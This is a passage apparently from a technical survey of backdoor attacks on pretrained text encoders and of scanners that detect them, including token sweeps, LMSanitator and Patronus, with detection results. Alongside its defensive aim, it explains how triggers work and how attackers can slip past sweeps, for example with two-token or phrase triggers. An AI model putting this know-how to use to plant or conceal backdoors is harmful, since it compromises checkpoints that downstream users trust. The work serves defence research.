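| Paraphrase or not (MRPC) | accuracy / F1 | 81.4 / 87.3 | 31.6 / 0 |
| Does the text answer the question (QNLI) | accuracy | 90.1 | 50.5 |
| Does one text imply the other (RTE) | accuracy | 66.4 | 47.3 |
| Finding answers in a text (SQuAD 2.0) | F1 | 75.0 | 60.9 |
| Finding names (CoNLL-2003) | F1 | 88.0 | 40.9 |

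In another experiment, replacing the correct word with its antonym produced a backdoor that didn't carry over to the later tasks. The proposed explanation is that antonyms fit the same contexts. A model that predicts "cold" for "hot" still has to represent the sentence's meaning, so its vectors presumably remain useful.

Chen and colleagues neither mention nor measure the [CLS] vector. The poisoned answers apply only at the hidden words, so any change to [CLS] is a side effect. But there must be a change in the fine-tuned classifiers, at least if they read [CLS] in the usual way, because their labels change. The scores suggest what kind of change it is. An F1 of 0 on MRPC means that the classifier never correctly recognised a paraphrase. Its accuracy was 31.62% whether the trigger was in the first text or the second, and RTE accuracy was likewise 47.29% in both cases. The simplest explanation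 is that these classifiers gave every triggered input the same label. (Chen and colleagues read the zero on CoLA as worse than random guessing, but a constant answer scores zero and so, on average, does guessing.)

Das and colleagues got a similar result on SST-2, where the model labeled 99.1% of triggered positive reviews as negative after ordinary fine-tuning. So BadPre may well make [CLS] vectors collapse, and if it does, a scan for collapse could catch it even though the attacker never chose a vector. Nobody seems to have measured whether the vectors collapse in the raw checkpoint.

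Even if a BadPre trigger pushes every text to one label, the attacker has little control over which label it is. Du and colleagues point out that BadPre is meant to spoil the model's performance, not to activate particular labels. BadPre trains its five triggers in the same way, so, unlike NeuBA's, they may well all produce the same label. If that label is "spam", the attacker can get legitimate mail blocked but can't get spam through.

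### Testing masked-word predictions

The most direct test for BadPre is to check how a trigger changes the model's masked-word predictions, since that is the behaviour the attacker trained. Given "The capital of France is [MASK].", a clean BERT should assign "Paris" a high probability, and adding an odd word elsewhere in the sentence should have little effect. If the added word is a BadPre trigger, the probability should drop sharply, and the model should make similar predictions for unrelated sentences containing the trigger.

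A user could mask one word in each of 100 clean sentences, insert every vocabulary token in turn, and record how much the correct word's probability falls. For BERT, this takes about 3 million short inputs, which is feasible on one graphics card. Tokens that cause a much larger drop than other rare tokens are possible triggers. The same test might detect BToP, which also acts at [MASK].

No study seems to have tested this scan either. Like other single-token scans, it can miss longer triggers. It also needs the layer that turns BERT's output vectors into word predictions, and an attacker can leave that layer out of the upload. The user could then train a new one on clean text with the encoder frozen, and the scan should still reveal a trigger that destroys information about the context.

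### Attacks and scans from 2025 and 2026

No checkpoint scanner from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been tested on RIPPLe or BadPre by its developers. Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus only on NeuBA and POR. Patronus searches for trigger words instead of target vectors, but it looks for words that make outputs cluster, so its chances of detecting RIPPLe or BadPre depend on whether their triggers have that effect. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has specified a target representation. Das and colleagues tested their method on RIPPLES and BadPre, but it filters the inputs of a finished classifier instead of scanning the checkpoint.

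There also seem to be no new BadPre-type attacks on encoders from these two years, and the closest successor to RIPPLe is the work on hiding side effects in *The Ripple Effect*. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) describes a backdoor in speech encoders that degrades performance on every downstream task tested, in some cases to random guessing. It is disruptive like BadPre, but the attacker chooses the output vector, so a disruptive backdoor can still have a fixed target. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) deals with generative models that act as agents, where the trigger can cause a terminal command instead of a wrong label.

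## Screening a checkpoint for collapsed outputs

A direct way to look for a trigger in a raw encoder is to insert each vocabulary word into some clean text and see which words have an unusual effect on the output vectors. A trigger with a fixed target vector moves a sentence's output much further than other words do, and it moves different sentences to nearly the same place. A user can measure both effects with only the checkpoint and some clean sentences.

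### An earlier check that counts labels

Kurita and colleagues proposed a word-by-word check in the 2020 paper that introduced RIPPLe. The user inserts one word into a sample of texts whose labels differ from the suspected target label, then computes the label flip rate, here the share of those texts that the classifier now gives the target label. The user repeats this for every word in the vocabulary and plots each word's flip rate against its frequency in a large collection of books. A common word may flip labels because of its meaning, as "terrible" presumably does to some positive reviews, but a rare, meaningless word should flip hardly any.

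Kurita and colleagues made these plots for three classifiers, each poisoned by an attacker who had the user's training data. The triggers stood well apart from other rare words for sentiment and toxicity, but were harder to pick out for spam, where the attack was weaker. They conclude that the check is only as effective as the triggers. They also expected that defenders would need a different check once attackers used triggers of several words.

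The check counts label flips, so it needs a fine-tuned classifier. A user with a raw checkpoint would first have to fine-tune it on a task of their choice, which might weaken the backdoor, and the result would cover only that classifier. Measuring output vectors instead avoids both problems.

### Two observations about triggers

Wei and colleagues base their scanner on two observations. Write dis(*a*, *b*) for the distance between the encoder's outputs for texts *a* and *b*. Let *t* be a trigger, and let *w* and *w*′ be ordinary words. For any clean sentence *x*,

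dis(*x* ⊕ *w*, *x* ⊕ *t*) ≫ dis(*x* ⊕ *w*, *x* ⊕ *w*′).

Swapping one inserted word for another hardly changes the output unless the new word is a trigger. Both sides of the formula compare texts that already contain an inserted word, so the small change that any insertion causes mostly cancels out.

The second observation concerns two different clean sentences, *x* and *y*:

dis(*x* ⊕ *t*, *y* ⊕ *t*) ≪ dis(*x*, *y*).

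Inserting the same trigger into both sentences brings their outputs close together, however different the sentences were before.

Wei and colleagues illustrate each observation with a small experiment on a BERT-base model that they had backdoored with POR. In the first, they picked a random sentence from SST-2 and inserted the triggers and 200 other random words, recording the [CLS] vector each time. When they plotted the vectors in two dimensions, those for versions with a trigger lay far from those for versions with ordinary words. In the second experiment, they took 200 SST-2 sentences and made a copy of each with a trigger added. The outputs for the original sentences were scattered across the plot, while those for the copies were almost at a single point.

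One sentence and 200 words are a small sample, and a plot that projects 768 dimensions onto two can make distant points look close. Wei and colleagues therefore also measured straight-line distances on six text classification datasets, using more POR models, and report that the results support both observations. This is good evidence for POR but weaker evidence for BadCSE, whose target vector lies among normal outputs.

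Zhao and colleagues state the same two observations in *Patronus*. The inequalities in their formulas are correct only if "dis" stands for similarity instead of distance.

### Two numbers for each candidate word

The observations translate into two numbers that a user can compute for any candidate word *w*. Take *n* clean sentences *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The displacement is the average distance that inserting *w* moves a sentence's output:

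*D*(*w*) = average over *i* of ‖ *f*(*x*ᵢ ⊕ *w*) − *f*(*x*ᵢ) ‖.

The spread ratio compares the average distance between sentences after the insertion with the average distance before it:

*R*(*w*) = [ average over pairs of ‖ *f*(*x*ᵢ ⊕ *w*) − *f*(*x*ⱼ ⊕ *w*) ‖ ] / [ average over pairs of ‖ *f*(*x*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*ⱼ) ‖ ].

An ordinary word should have a small *D* and an *R* close to 1, while a trigger with a fixed target vector should have a large *D* and an *R* close to 0. The threshold for a large *D* depends on the model, so the user can compare each word's displacement with the vocabulary median.

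In this invented example, an encoder outputs only two numbers per sentence, and its clean outputs for three sentences are (1, 1), (4, 5) and (1, 5). The distances between them are 5, 4 and 3, with an average of 4. The table shows what happens when the user inserts four different words.

| Inserted word | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | *D* | *R* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary word | (1, 1.5) | (4, 5.5) | (1, 5) | 0.33 | 0.96 |
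| Word that shifts every output equally | (4, −3) | (7, 1) | (4, 1) | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Trigger with a fixed target vector | (−5, −7) | (−4.7, −6.6) | (−5, −6.6) | 12.5 | 0.10 |
| Trigger that reverses the vector | (−1, −1) | (−4, −5) | (−1, −5) | 8.6 | 1.00 |

For the fixed-vector trigger, the distances between sentences shrink to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Their average is 0.4, a tenth of what it was.

The last row imitates the version of BadCSE that reverses each vector. A test for collapse alone would miss it, but its displacement is clearly abnormal. Displacement alone isn't reliable evidence either, because a clean model can also produce the pattern in the second row. Wei and colleagues searched clean models with gradients and sometimes found inserted vectors that moved the outputs a long way but left them scattered. A large *D* with an *R* near 1 therefore needs a closer look, such as checking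 whether the new vectors are the old ones reversed.

The displacement and spread ratio for BERT follow from the cosine similarities that Zhao and colleagues measured, given earlier, if the distance is 1 minus the cosine. The backdoored model has a displacement of 0.92 and a spread ratio of 0.03, compared with 0.03 and 0.96 for the clean model. These gaps are wide enough that even a crude threshold would separate the two models.

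Zhao and colleagues confirm candidate triggers with a similar pair of numbers. They accept a word as a trigger if the cosine similarity between a sentence's outputs with and without it is below 0.4 and the similarity between the outputs of different sentences containing it is above 0.9. On a mixture of ordinary words and real triggers, this rule was 98.7% accurate, and accuracy stayed above 97% when they varied the first threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 and the second from 0.85 to 0.95.

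Their second threshold is absolute, whereas *R* is relative to the spread before insertion. The difference matters for clean models whose outputs are already all similar, a problem covered in a later section. In such a model, any two sentences might pass the 0.9 threshold without a trigger, but *R* would still be near 1.

### The cost of trying every token

The uncased BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Inserting each one into 50 sentences takes

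30,522 × 50 = 1,526,100

forward passes, plus 50 for the clean sentences. Wei and colleagues ran 1,000 inputs, one at a time, through a prompt-tuned BERT-base on an RTX 3090 graphics card in 8.4 seconds. At that speed the sweep would take about three and a half hours, and processing the inputs in batches should make it much faster. For RoBERTa-large, with 50,265 tokens and 19.2 seconds per 1,000 inputs, the same estimate is 13 hours. A gradient search takes Wei and colleagues about seven minutes on BERT-base, but it can fail to converge, while a sweep is certain to test every token.

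In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) swept the vocabularies of 40 clean text-embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for uses such as search. They were looking for "sticky tokens", which pull the similarity of any two sentences towards a typical value when inserted repeatedly. Two of their shortcuts would also help a user looking for triggers.

Screening can skip tokens that text can't produce on their own. For models with the 30,522-token BERT vocabulary, this left 23,699 tokens to test. Most of the discarded tokens are probably unused slots and pieces such as "##f", which can only continue a word. An attacker has to send the trigger as text, so a piece that never occurs on its own can't be the whole trigger.

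The second shortcut is to test in two rounds. Chen and colleagues scored each token on five sentence pairs, kept the top 2%, and retested only those on the full set. With five sentences in the first round and 50 in the second, a trigger sweep over BERT would need about 118,000 passes plus 24,000, less than a tenth of the original number. Five sentences should usually be enough to put a planted trigger on the shortlist because its effect is so large.

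The second round also improves accuracy. If an ordinary token had a 1.3% chance of passing as a trigger, the overall error rate in the test by Zhao and colleagues, a sweep of 30,522 tokens would wrongly flag about 400. The true rate may be far lower, since some of the errors in that test could have been missed triggers. Still, a user should retest every flagged token on sentences not used in the first round.

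Retesting removes chance errors, but some tokens have a consistent effect on clean models. Chen and colleagues found 868 sticky tokens in their 40 models, including stray symbols, word fragments and special tokens such as [SEP], which BERT uses to separate texts. In one model, Sentence-T5, adding "lucrarea" several times brought the similarity of most sentence pairs to about 0.8. Sticky tokens also cut that model's score on a medical search task from 28.6 to 13.7, so they can override much of a text's content. An odd token with a strong effect therefore isn't proof of an attack. The results don't show how low the spread ratio would go, because Chen and colleagues added the token to only one sentence of each pair.

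They inserted each token eight times. More copies strengthen the effect of sticky tokens and so probably cause more false alarms, but some planted triggers, such as "the" in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, work only when repeated. Zhao and colleagues inserted triggers three times per text when they planted their backdoors. A user could first screen with three copies and then retest the flagged tokens with one.

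### Triggers that a token sweep misses

In the cased BERT models that Wei and colleagues tested, a token sweep never forms the trigger "cf", because the tokenizer splits it into "c" and "##f" and the sweep inserts each piece separately. ALBERT's tokenizer splits "tq" into three pieces, including a marker for the start of the word. Whether a sweep covers a string therefore depends on both the model and the trigger.

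This gap is fairly easy to close for short strings, because the user can insert text instead of single tokens. The English alphabet gives 676 two-letter strings and 17,576 three-letter strings, so testing all of them on 50 sentences takes about 913,000 passes. Testing ordinary words that the tokenizer splits is also manageable. Zhao and colleagues search a list of 7,000 words, each up to six tokens long, and testing that list on the same 50 sentences would take only 350,000 passes. But this would cover only words on the list, and an attacker can use an obscure name or book title.

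Phrases take much longer to screen. Testing each of BERT's roughly 930 million ordered token pairs in just one sentence would take three months at the speed above, and testing them in 50 sentences would take 12 years. A large platform could split the pairs across many graphics cards, but testing every triple in even one sentence would take more than 7,000 years on one card.

A sweep may still catch a phrase by accident, because part of a long trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. Wei and colleagues suggest this may be why their scanner detected phrases slightly more often than single words. Backdoored models can also react to words that nobody planted. Only 41% of the single tokens that Zhao and colleagues flagged in backdoored models were planted triggers, and they attribute the rest to blends of several planted backdoors. An unplanned trigger is as useful as a planted one to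 a user who only needs to know whether the checkpoint is safe.

An attacker who expects a sweep of single tokens can use a trigger that requires more than one. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes triggers made of two tokens, such as "cf" and "bb", that work only together. The training data includes clean texts, texts with both tokens, and texts with only one of the two, which keep their correct labels. In one example, the model still classified a review as positive with 98% confidence when it contained "cf", but classified it as negative with 99% confidence when it also contained "bb" a few words later.

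In Li and colleagues' main test, on SST-2 after fine-tuning with a high learning rate, the two-token trigger flipped 54.5% of labels, nearly as many as a single-token trigger (56.5%) and far more than the 8.9% for a clean model. Accuracy was about the same on texts with one of the tokens (87.9%) as on clean texts (87.5%). They were attacking a known type of task, so their training used labels. But an attacker could presumably do the same with target vectors by training the encoder to give its normal output whenever only one of the tokens is present, so that neither token would stand out in a sweep.

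The screen also misses triggers that are sentence patterns, because there is no string to insert. If the trigger is a grammatical structure or a writing style, the user would have to guess the pattern and rewrite the test sentences to match it. Even then, similar outputs would be hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary texts with texts rewritten in a biblical style and found that the average cosine similarity between texts rose from 0.88 to 0.99. Texts with token triggers reached only 0.89 in the same comparison, so the comparison probably didn't capture the collapse that a planted token causes, and the shared style alone may explain much of the increase for the biblical texts. A user who tried this test would need to run the same rewritten texts through a clean model.

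### Which output to read

The first output to check is the [CLS] vector, since NeuBA and the standard version of POR act on it. Averaging all the token outputs is a poor substitute because POR would move only one of them. For a 20-token text, the average would move about a twentieth as far as the [CLS] vector.

BToP attacks the [MASK] output, which exists only when the input contains a masked word. The user can add one by ending each test sentence with a template such as "It was [MASK]." The template has to be the same in the clean and altered versions, so that the inserted word is the only difference between them.

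To find triggers tied to the outputs of ordinary tokens, the user has to compare each word's vector before and after the insertion. An inserted token shifts every later token by one position, so comparing position 7 with position 7 would often compare two different words and make harmless insertions look like large displacements. Wang and colleagues instead look for similarity among the tokens of a single sentence, which is covered below with attention patterns.

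Checking all these outputs needs hardly any extra computation, because one forward pass produces a vector for every token. If each test sentence ends with the template, the user can calculate *D* and *R* for [CLS], [MASK], a few ordinary words and the average. The results should stay separate, because a trigger may collapse one output and leave the rest almost unchanged.

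## Recovering the attacker's target vector by optimisation

Optimisation doesn't need a list of candidate triggers, whereas a sweep can only find a trigger that is among the strings the user inserts. The user adds a few vectors to the input and adjusts them using gradients until the output behaves as it would under a backdoor. The main published method of this kind for text encoders is LMSanitator, by Wei and colleagues, which recovers the target vector but not the trigger's wording, because earlier methods that search for the wording do badly on these backdoors.

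### Why searches for trigger words fail

Gradient searches over text tend to produce embeddings that match no token. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a classifier with the trigger "immensity". A search over embeddings found a vector that changed the label of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", worked only 25% of the time. A search over tokens also failed. It adjusted three positions independently and returned "im", "van" and "duty" instead of the trigger's tokens, "im", "men" and "sity". The returned tokens worked 70% of the time.

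PICCOLO adjusts whole words instead. It represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities *p* over about 7,000 common words and feeds the classifier the corresponding average of their embeddings:

*e* = *p* × *M*(words to tokens) × *M*(tokens to embeddings).

In PICCOLO, the tokens of a word share one probability, so "im", "men" and "sity" in "immensity" become more or less likely together. When Liu and colleagues treated the tokens separately, accuracy on one set of test models fell from 0.907 to 0.819. PICCOLO doesn't have to recover a trigger exactly, because it also checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words.

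DBS, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, mixes the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Token *j* gets the weight

αⱼ = exp(*w*ⱼ / λ) / Σₖ exp(*w*ₖ / λ),

where the search adjusts the scores *w*, and λ is a temperature. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which is a blend that no text can produce. A temperature of 0.2 gives the top token 99.3% of the weight. But a low temperature also makes the loss surface rugged, so the search gets stuck on the wrong tokens. DBS therefore starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually, and raises it again if the loss stays high.

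Like Neural Cleanse, both methods take each label in turn and search for a trigger that makes the model predict it. This works well for backdoors with a fixed label. PICCOLO's area under the ROC curve was about 0.9 across 3,839 clean and backdoored models. For a poisoned encoder, Shen, Liu and colleagues suggest training a classifier on it and scanning the classifier.

Wei and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 12 encoders, each with six backdoors planted using POR. They trained a head on each encoder to sort news into four topics, then ran PICCOLO five times per topic, for 240 runs in total. Only eight runs converged, across five encoders, and none found a planted trigger. They found adversarial samples instead, which change the label without using the backdoor. LMSanitator, with 20 runs per encoder, converged 93 times and found at least one true target vector in every encoder.

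To explain the failures, they plotted PICCOLO's loss around a correct trigger. With an ordinary fixed-label backdoor, the loss rises gently away from the trigger. With POR, the low-loss region is small and surrounded by peaks, so a search that starts elsewhere is unlikely to reach it. They also note that PICCOLO's word encoding adds layers in front of the model, which makes convergence harder.

PICCOLO's failure to find any true trigger may have a simpler cause, though. It can only return words from its vocabulary, and the default triggers in these experiments were strings such as "cf" and "tq", which a list of common words probably lacks. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a later comparison of inversion methods, leaves PICCOLO out of the tests with the trigger "mb" for this reason. If nobody added the planted strings to the list, PICCOLO couldn't have found them, whatever the loss surface looked like. The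 plot is better evidence of a convergence problem than this failure, since it's centred on a correct trigger.

The case against DBS is even weaker, because Wei and colleagues didn't run it. They argue that DBS differs from PICCOLO only in how it filters out poor solutions, which doesn't help if the search never reaches a good one. But they blame PICCOLO's failure on a rugged loss surface, and a high temperature in DBS also smooths the surface, so DBS might do better than they expect.

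### The three losses

LMSanitator trains vectors instead of searching for trigger words, and it needs no labels. It runs two frozen copies of the encoder on the same clean sentences. One copy receives each sentence unchanged. For the other, LMSanitator splits the sentence's embeddings at a random position and inserts seven trainable vectors. Most words have one to three tokens, so seven vectors are enough for triggers of up to three words.

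The trainable vectors don't have to match any token. This is acceptable in LMSanitator because the method is meant to recover the output vector, but it would be a serious flaw in a search for the trigger itself, as "lankan" shows.

Let *F*(*x*) be the output for sentence *x* with the trainable vectors and *F*₀(*x*) the output without them. The distance loss is

*L*_D = −E[ MSE( *F*(*x*), *F*₀(*x*) ) ].

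This loss falls as the inserted vectors push the output further from its original value. Without it, the search could converge on vectors that make the outputs slightly more alike but don't activate a backdoor.

The diversity loss measures whether different sentences now give the same output. For each output coordinate, take its values across a batch of sentences, turn them into probabilities and compute the Shannon entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal:

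*L*_div = −(average entropy over the coordinates).

Wei and colleagues don't specify how to turn the values into probabilities, but a softmax across the batch would fit their thresholds. For a batch of 32 sentences, the loss then reaches its minimum of −ln 32, or about −3.466, only when every sentence has the same output. Without the diversity loss, the search would accept vectors that move the outputs a long way but leave them scattered, as sometimes happens in clean models.

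Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, and its clean outputs for two sentences are (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.2, 0.4). With a batch of two, the lowest possible diversity loss is −ln 2, or −0.693.

| Inserted vectors | Output 1 | Output 2 | *L*_D | *L*_div | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act like an ordinary word | (0.3, −0.4) | (−0.2, 0.5) | −0.005 | −0.632 | −0.637 |
| Shift both outputs equally | (1.2, 0.6) | (0.8, 1.4) | −1.000 | −0.646 | −1.646 |
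| Activate a backdoor | (−1, 1) | (−0.98, 0.98) | −1.086 | −0.693 | −1.779 |

The sum clearly separates the ordinary word from the harmless shift and the backdoor, but it hardly separates those two from each other. Entropy changes little over the relevant range, so a large distance can hide poor convergence between the outputs. LMSanitator therefore applies a separate threshold to the diversity loss after the search.

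A third term, the path loss, is for models with several planted vectors. If one of them is easy to reach, the search may keep returning to it. With *cᵢ* for the output vectors found so far, the path loss is

*L*_P = −maxᵢ MSE( *F*(*x*), *cᵢ* ).

When one vector has been found, this penalises outputs close to it. When several have been found, the published formula uses the distance to the farthest one, so the loss can be low even if the search has landed exactly on a known vector, as long as another known vector is far away. The distance to the nearest known vector seems better suited to the purpose and may be worth trying in a reimplementation.

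Even in this form, the path loss greatly reduces the number of restarts needed. In one BERT-base experiment, LMSanitator found three different target vectors in 53 restarts with the path loss, but only two in 1,000 restarts without it.

The full objective is λ_D *L*_D + λ_div *L*_div + λ_P *L*_P, with default weights of 1, 1 and 0.5. When Wei and colleagues varied the balance between the distance and diversity terms, equal weights gave the fewest missed backdoors on all four encoders they tested. They recommend a path weight between 0.25 and 0.5 because a larger weight makes convergence harder.

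### From restarts to a verdict

Most of the loss surface is flat, so a single search usually fails to converge. On RoBERTa-large with one planted vector, only about one search in 20 converged. LMSanitator therefore restarts the search from different points, an idea Wei and colleagues took from fuzz testing, in which programmers feed software many random inputs to find bugs. Restart number *s* copies its starting vectors from seven consecutive rows of the embedding table, beginning at row 70*s*. Thirty restarts therefore take all their starting vectors from the first 2,037 rows.

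If each restart succeeds independently with probability 1/20, the chance that at least one of 30 succeeds is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79.

This is close to the detection rates of 77% and 80% that Wei and colleagues measured when they planted a single vector in RoBERTa-large. By the same formula, a user would need 59 restarts for a 95% chance. The odds improve with several planted vectors, because the search can converge on any of them.

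The flat loss surface also makes it hard to choose a learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the vectors. Small steps make almost no progress there, but large steps jump over the narrow region where the loss is low. LMSanitator starts with a large rate and cuts it to 1% of its initial value once any part of the gradient exceeds 0.005, which indicates that the search has reached a slope. This switch made no difference on BERT-base, but without it searches on RoBERTa-base hardly ever converged.

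Each restart runs for up to four passes over the data. The distance loss tends to fall first, and the diversity loss falls mostly in the last two passes, so LMSanitator abandons a restart that has made no progress after two passes. If the final distance loss is below a threshold, typically −0.1 or −0.2, the output becomes a candidate target vector.

This test is easy to pass. If a target vector consists of 1s and −1s and is unrelated to the clean output, the mean squared distance between them is 1 plus the mean square of the clean output's coordinates, so the distance loss is below −1. Two filters then remove weaker candidates.

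Extreme inputs can cause strange outputs even in a clean model, so one filter rejects a candidate if any number in the seven trained vectors is outside the range of values in the model's embedding table. The filter checks each number separately, so a vector can pass without resembling any token.

The other filter rejects candidates with a diversity loss above a threshold, usually −3.446, which is 0.02 above the minimum of −3.466. If the probabilities come from a softmax, a small variance σ² in a coordinate raises the loss by about σ²/2, so the threshold corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.2 across the batch. For a target vector of 1s and −1s, this is a fairly strict test of whether the outputs have collapsed.

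If any candidate survives after 30 restarts, LMSanitator classifies the checkpoint as backdoored. Otherwise it classifies it as clean.

A user who gets an alarm can insert the trained vectors into new sentences and check that the outputs still converge, but the alarm could still be false if no text can produce those vectors. A better check would combine the two kinds of scan by searching the vocabulary for real tokens that move the output close to the recovered vector. Finding such a token would be nearly conclusive evidence of a backdoor, but the search could also miss a real backdoor because the trigger might be a phrase. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

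### Detection on 960 models

Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator on 480 backdoored and 480 clean models, divided equally among four encoders. The attacks were POR, NeuBA, BToP and the version of POR that ties the trigger to the outputs of ordinary tokens. Each backdoored model had six triggers, drawn at random from 100 single words and 100 two-word phrases. The researchers discarded models in which the attack's training hadn't converged, so failed attacks shouldn't account for many of the misses.

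The clean models were copies of the four public encoders, fine-tuned on six datasets with 20 random seeds. They are therefore closely related and don't represent the variety of checkpoints on a public repository.

| Encoder | Clean models flagged | POR missed | NeuBA missed | BToP missed | Token-level POR missed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | 8 of 120 | 2 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 85.4% |
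| RoBERTa-base | 13 of 120 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 94.6% |
| BERT-large | 8 of 120 | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 93.3% |
| BERT-base | 0 of 120 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 97.9% |
| All four | 29 of 480 | 2 of 120 | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 19 of 120 | 92.8% |

LMSanitator's accuracy varied widely by type of backdoor. It missed only three of the 240 models with POR or BToP backdoors, but 37 of the 240 with NeuBA or token-level backdoors. On RoBERTa-large, it missed more than a third of the models with NeuBA backdoors and more than a third of those with token-level backdoors.

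Wei and colleagues attribute the misses on large models to slower convergence, which agrees with the one-in-20 figure. But slower convergence doesn't explain why NeuBA is so much harder to find than POR in the same encoder. They suspect that some clean sentences already activate NeuBA's backdoor. If so, inserting a trigger moves those sentences' representations very little, and the distance loss provides a weaker signal.

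They also conclude that false alarms are more common on base models, and recommend more restarts for large models and fewer for base ones. Their counts don't really support the claim about false alarms, since the two large encoders had 16 and the two base encoders had 13. All 13 came from RoBERTa-base, so the type of encoder seems to matter at least as much as its size. BERT-base had no false alarms, so using fewer restarts on it would probably only cause more misses.

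The false alarm rate also depends on which output is scanned. Scans of the [CLS] vector produced 24 of the 29 false alarms, although they made up only half of the tests on clean models. They flagged nine of 60 clean RoBERTa-base models.

### Tuning and running time

These results depend on the distance threshold, the diversity threshold and the initial learning rate, which Wei and colleagues chose for each encoder architecture using five shadow models in which they had planted BToP backdoors.

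| Encoder | Distance threshold | Diversity threshold | Initial learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | −0.1 | −3.446 | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa-base | −0.5 | −3.449 | 0.02 |
| BERT-large | −0.2 | −3.446 | 0.002 |
| BERT-base | −0.2 | −3.446 | 0.002 |

The learning rates differ by a factor of ten between the two families, so settings for one may not work for the other. A user with a different architecture would have to make new shadow models. Making five on one RTX 3090 graphics card would take about two hours for RoBERTa-base and under six for RoBERTa-large, at the speeds Wei and colleagues report for planting backdoors.

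The user also needs a clean checkpoint to make shadow models from. This is no problem for an established architecture. But if the suspect checkpoint is the only one with its architecture, any shadow model made from it would already contain the checkpoint's backdoor, if there is one.

A scan takes much less time than the tuning. The table below gives the times on one RTX 3090. A detection scan uses 30 restarts, while a full search for all the planted vectors uses 1,000.

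| Encoder | Detection, base | Detection, large | Full search, base | Full search, large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALBERT | 6 min | 16 min | 3 h 52 min | 9 h 18 min |
| BERT | 7 min | 16 min | 3 h 25 min | 13 h 40 min |
| DeBERTa | 9 min | 15 min | 5 h 31 min | 13 h 54 min |
| ERNIE 2.0 | 6 min | 17 min | 3 h 42 min | 9 h 51 min |
| RoBERTa | 6 min | 16 min | 3 h 40 min | 11 h 12 min |
| XLNet | 17 min | 44 min | 9 h 18 min | 24 h 22 min |

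Sixty restarts on RoBERTa-large would take about half an hour, so running time is no reason to stop at 30 on a model that large. But each extra restart could also raise a false alarm, and Wei and colleagues don't report how the false positive rate grows with the number of restarts.

### Finding every planted vector

Finding one target vector is enough to reject a checkpoint, but a user who wants to keep it and filter out triggers needs to find as many as possible. Wei and colleagues tested this recovery on 42 backdoored models of 12 types, each with six planted vectors. Because the user already knows that the model has a backdoor, Wei and colleagues could use looser settings, such as a distance threshold of −0.1 instead of −0.5 for RoBERTa-base.

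After 1,000 restarts per model, LMSanitator had found 239 of the 252 vectors planted in the 42 models, or 94.8%. When it instead stopped after 200 restarts in a row had found nothing new, it still found 228. Stopping early can therefore save time, but it missed 11 more vectors.

The search also returned the mixtures of planted vectors mentioned earlier. One of them was very similar to the output for a text containing both "qt" and "pt". In an idealised case, two target vectors have the sign patterns (+, +, −, −) and (+, −, +, −) across the four quarters of the output, and their average is 1 in the first quarter, −1 in the last and 0 in between. Seven trainable vectors have room for two short triggers at once, so such combinations aren't surprising.

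Mixtures are good evidence of a backdoor, but they make it hard to tell how many triggers the attacker planted. Six triggers can form 15 pairs, so a list of ten recovered vectors doesn't mean that there are ten triggers or that the list is complete.

Wei and colleagues also searched the two checkpoints that NeuBA's developers published on Hugging Face. These are a useful test because another group made them and used unusual triggers. In the BERT model, the triggers are mathematical symbols such as "≈" and "∈", and in the RoBERTa model they include "Kinnikuman" and "practition". After 1,000 restarts, LMSanitator found five of the six target vectors in BERT and all six in RoBERTa. This was a full search of models already known to be backdoored, so it doesn't show whether the 30-restart scan would have flagged them.

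### Later searches

The closest successor is Patronus, the 2025 scanner by Zhao and colleagues, which again searches for trigger words but, like LMSanitator, does not depend on labels. It looks for eight triggers at a time, inserting its current guess for each into a batch of clean sentences. It then computes the same kind of contrastive loss that the UOR attack lowers by changing the model's weights, and lowers it by changing the guessed words instead.

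To choose a replacement for the current token *t*, Patronus estimates how much each token *w* in the vocabulary would change the loss:

change ≈ (*e*_w − *e*_t) · ∇*L*.

Here *e* is a token's embedding and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss at the current token's embedding. Suppose the gradient is (2, −1) and the current embedding is (1, 1). The estimated change in loss is −2 for a token at (0, 1) and −1 for a token at (1, 2), so the first looks better. The estimate is only reliable for small changes in the embedding, so Patronus tries the five most promising tokens in the model and keeps the best three combinations of triggers for the next step. After each round, it removes the triggers it has found from the vocabulary and searches again.

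Zhao and colleagues ran Patronus on 436 models with NeuBA or POR backdoors, and it flagged all but one. It flagged none of 15 clean models, but 15 is too few to establish a low false positive rate.

They also measured how many of the planted triggers each method found. The token triggers were single tokens such as "dh", and the word triggers were words that usually span several tokens, such as "pulchritude". The ranges cover three attacks, and the times are totals for 30 models.

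| Method | Token triggers found | Word triggers found | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patronus, five rounds | 99–100% | 77–86% | 12–32 |
| Patronus, faster version, five rounds | 89–94% | 59–78% | 2–5 |
| LMSanitator, rebuilt, 100 rounds | 90–93% | 61–76% | 20–104 |

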